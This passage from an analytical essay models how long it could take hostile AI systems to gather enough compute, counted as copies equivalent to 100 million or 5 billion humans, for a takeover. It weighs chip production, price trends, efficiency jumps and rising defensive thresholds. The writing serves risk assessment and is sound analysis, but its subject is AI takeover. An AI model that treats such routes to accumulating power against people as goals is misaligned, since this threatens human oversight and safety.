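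The effect would be delayed because installed chips keep running. If capacity grew 3.4-fold in 2027 and production then slowed in this way, total capacity would still more than double in 2028. The wait for 100 million human-equivalents would rise from 3.1 to 5 years, and the wait for 5 billion would almost double to about 12 years. Most of the wait for 5 billion falls after 2027, so a production slowdown protects humanity much more if the threshold is high.

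The April 2025 forecast predicted that memory chips and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors, would limit production before wafers did. Its projection of the world's stock was a little low for 2025. It may also be wrong about when wafers will become the limit, but the reasoning is sound, because an industry that already uses much of the available factory space can't keep multiplying its output by taking over more.

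Weak demand could slow production earlier, because companies with idle chips would presumably order fewer. Li and Bye calculate that using just a fifth of the projected computing power to serve paying customers at current prices would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Leading developers' revenue has been growing fivefold a year, but at that pace it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Prices will probably fall, which would narrow the gap, but Li and Bye think a glut of agents is possible.

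Epoch AI's analysis from May 2026 suggests a chip shortage rather than a glut. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as employees at Meta or Apple do, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The upper figure is eight times what Nvidia's newest chips could have produced in late 2025 with the longest requests. A shortage would keep factories busy and raise the price hostile AIs pay to rent chips, whereas a glut would lower it. If a glut slowed production, the wait would therefore grow by less than the formula suggests, because the hostile share could rise at the same time.

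Even if chip production stopped completely, 1% of today's stock would reach 100 million human-equivalents in a little over nine years and 5 billion in 19, assuming efficiency rose 1.5-fold each year. If efficiency tripled each year, it would reach 100 million in three and a half years, only slightly later than in the case with constant growth.

Each copy may also need more computation as models reason at greater length. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures this through more than 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models. It finds that the price of a given model falls only about 10% a year, while the price adjusted for the quality of the models on sale fell by about half each year. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than the price per token fell.

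If that continues, the AI industry can complete more tasks only by spending more money. In AI 2027's forecast, a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing power each year as the year before. If annual sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year, spending on it grows only about 1.8-fold. At that rate, reaching 100 million human-equivalents takes 6.5 years, more than double the original figure.

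This is the best case for the compute-scarcity argument that current data support, but it should be treated with caution. Reasoning models complete tasks that earlier models could not, so part of the extra cost reflects greater ability. Zhu's index is also sensitive to the choice of tests. Excluding tests that models may have seen in training hardly changes the ranking of models, but it changes the yearly rate of price change by two thirds of its original value.

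**Sudden efficiency gains.** Prices fall much faster when performance is held fixed. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. No other transformative technology has become cheaper so quickly (Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, October 8, 2026). If spending grows 1.8-fold a year, even a 9-fold annual fall in cost would multiply the number of copies by about 16 a year, reaching the threshold of 100 million in 1.4 years.

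The two estimates of how fast prices fall imply waits of 1.4 and 6.5 years for the same threshold. Much of the difference arises because Epoch AI's figures hold the model's ability constant, while Zhu's price per task includes the cost of newer models that think for longer. If a fixed level of ability is enough for a takeover, the number of copies at that level will grow very fast once the first model reaches it. If each attempt needs the newest model because the defenders have it too, the slower rate of price decline is more relevant.

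Efficiency can also improve in a single step. A new method that cuts the compute each copy needs by a factor of k shortens the wait by ln(k) ÷ ln(g) years, so a tenfold gain removes 1.9 years at 3.4-fold growth. In the compute forecast for *AI 2027*, for example, the company's best model shrinks from about 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 while becoming far more capable. The same chips could then run five times as many copies, equivalent to 1.3 years of growth.

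A burst of AI research like the one in *AI 2027*, with training costs halving every few days, five to ten times in a row, might bring a larger gain. If running costs fell as much, though they might fall less, the burst would remove 2.8 to 5.7 years of protection within a few weeks. People can see a slowdown in chip production coming years ahead from orders for factory equipment, but they might learn of a better algorithm only after its developer had installed it on every chip.

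Fewer copies may be enough for a takeover if each copy becomes more capable. Suppose that every year, longer thinking doubles the computation per task and also halves the threshold. The two effects cancel, so the wait is no longer than if models had not changed. This is a reason to at least partly discount the 6.5 years that flat prices imply.

Cannell expects the threshold to rise, because people get more chips and better AI tools each year. If the supply of hostile copies grows 3.4-fold a year, it reaches a fixed threshold of 100 million in 3.1 years. If the threshold starts at 100 million but doubles each year, the gap closes by a factor of only 1.7 a year, and reaching the threshold takes 7.2 years. If the threshold also rises 3.4-fold a year, hostile AIs with a constant share of the chips never reach it.
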